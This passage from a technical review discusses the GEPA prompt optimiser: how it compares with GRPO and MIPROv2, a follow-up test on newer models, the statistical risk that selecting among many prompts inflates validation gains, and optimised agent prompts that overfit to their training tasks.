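GEPA beat GRPO by about 6 points on average with a sixth of the attempts. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. GEPA used most of its attempts only to measure how good a prompt was, and 79 to 737 training attempts were enough to find the best one. On AIME, GRPO won by 6 points. A prompt can explain how to search for a document, but skill at competition mathematics may be harder to put into instructions.

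This comparison changes several things at once, because GEPA reads text that GRPO doesn't, edits a prompt instead of parameters, and searches differently. Another of the team's experiments helps separate these effects. GEPA's average on the first four tasks fell from 61.3% to 54.9% when it always rewrote the current best prompt instead of choosing from a varied pool. On the same tasks, GRPO averaged 51.1%, and MIPROv2, an older optimiser that uses scores to search for good instructions and examples, averaged 55.1%. Reading the records therefore gave GEPA no advantage over MIPROv2 until it had a better way of choosing which prompt to improve.

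Written lessons have the advantage that another model can use them, unlike changed parameters. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3-8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from a different developer, by 9 points.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested GEPA on two newer models in October. On 250 competition maths problems, it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 82.8% to 90.4%. On HotpotQA, where GEPA had made its largest gain in the original study, it helped neither model, and with Qwen it returned the starting prompt unchanged.

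The HotpotQA result is less of a contradiction than it seems. The newer test gave the models all the documents, so they didn't need lessons about writing search queries, and they already did well with a one-line prompt. In maths, Qwen improved by solving more problems, while DeepSeek improved mostly by finishing more of its answers in a form that the checker could read. The study confirms that GEPA can help, but it didn't include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't retest the comparison with GRPO.

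GEPA also seems to help less when the prompt is already good. In a pilot by Giummarra and colleagues, it couldn't improve on a carefully written one. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA on the prompt for a model that reviews an agent's use of tools. The prompt grew from 358 tokens to 1,599, and accuracy rose by 1.5 points on one part of the test and 2.8 on another.

A written lesson can also be wrong, and its validation score is a weak safeguard. If an optimiser tries k prompts on n tasks and keeps the best, luck alone produces an apparent gain of about

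(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where σ measures how much the difference between two prompts varies from task to task. Giummarra and colleagues put this at 3.8 points for DeepSeek on HotpotQA. GEPA's best prompt had gained only 1.3 points there, and on new questions it scored slightly below the original. On the maths problems, the gain of 6.0 points was well above the 3.4 expected from luck, and it carried over. The team also tested SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice for the agent. On HotpotQA with Qwen, the document raised the validation score from 62.0% to 77.6% but lowered the score on new questions by 3.2 points.

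Lessons can be correct but too specific. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used GEPA to optimise the prompt of a GPT-5.5 agent that carries out difficult command-line tasks. The agent's success rate on the tasks used for optimisation rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. When the team added new tasks, the optimised agent scored 54.5% on the whole set, compared with 56.8% for the agent with its original prompt. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, and much of it consisted of lessons about particular tasks, including details that appeared to be taken directly from those tasks.

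That drop is small. The percentages are consistent with 22 tasks tried twice each, which would mean the two agents differ by a single try. The team also works for the company whose optimiser did best in the study. That optimiser rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do, and its agent scored 72.7% on the expanded set before any further optimisation. GEPA's agent also reached 72.7% after a second round that included the new tasks, by which point its prompt had grown to 195 lines.
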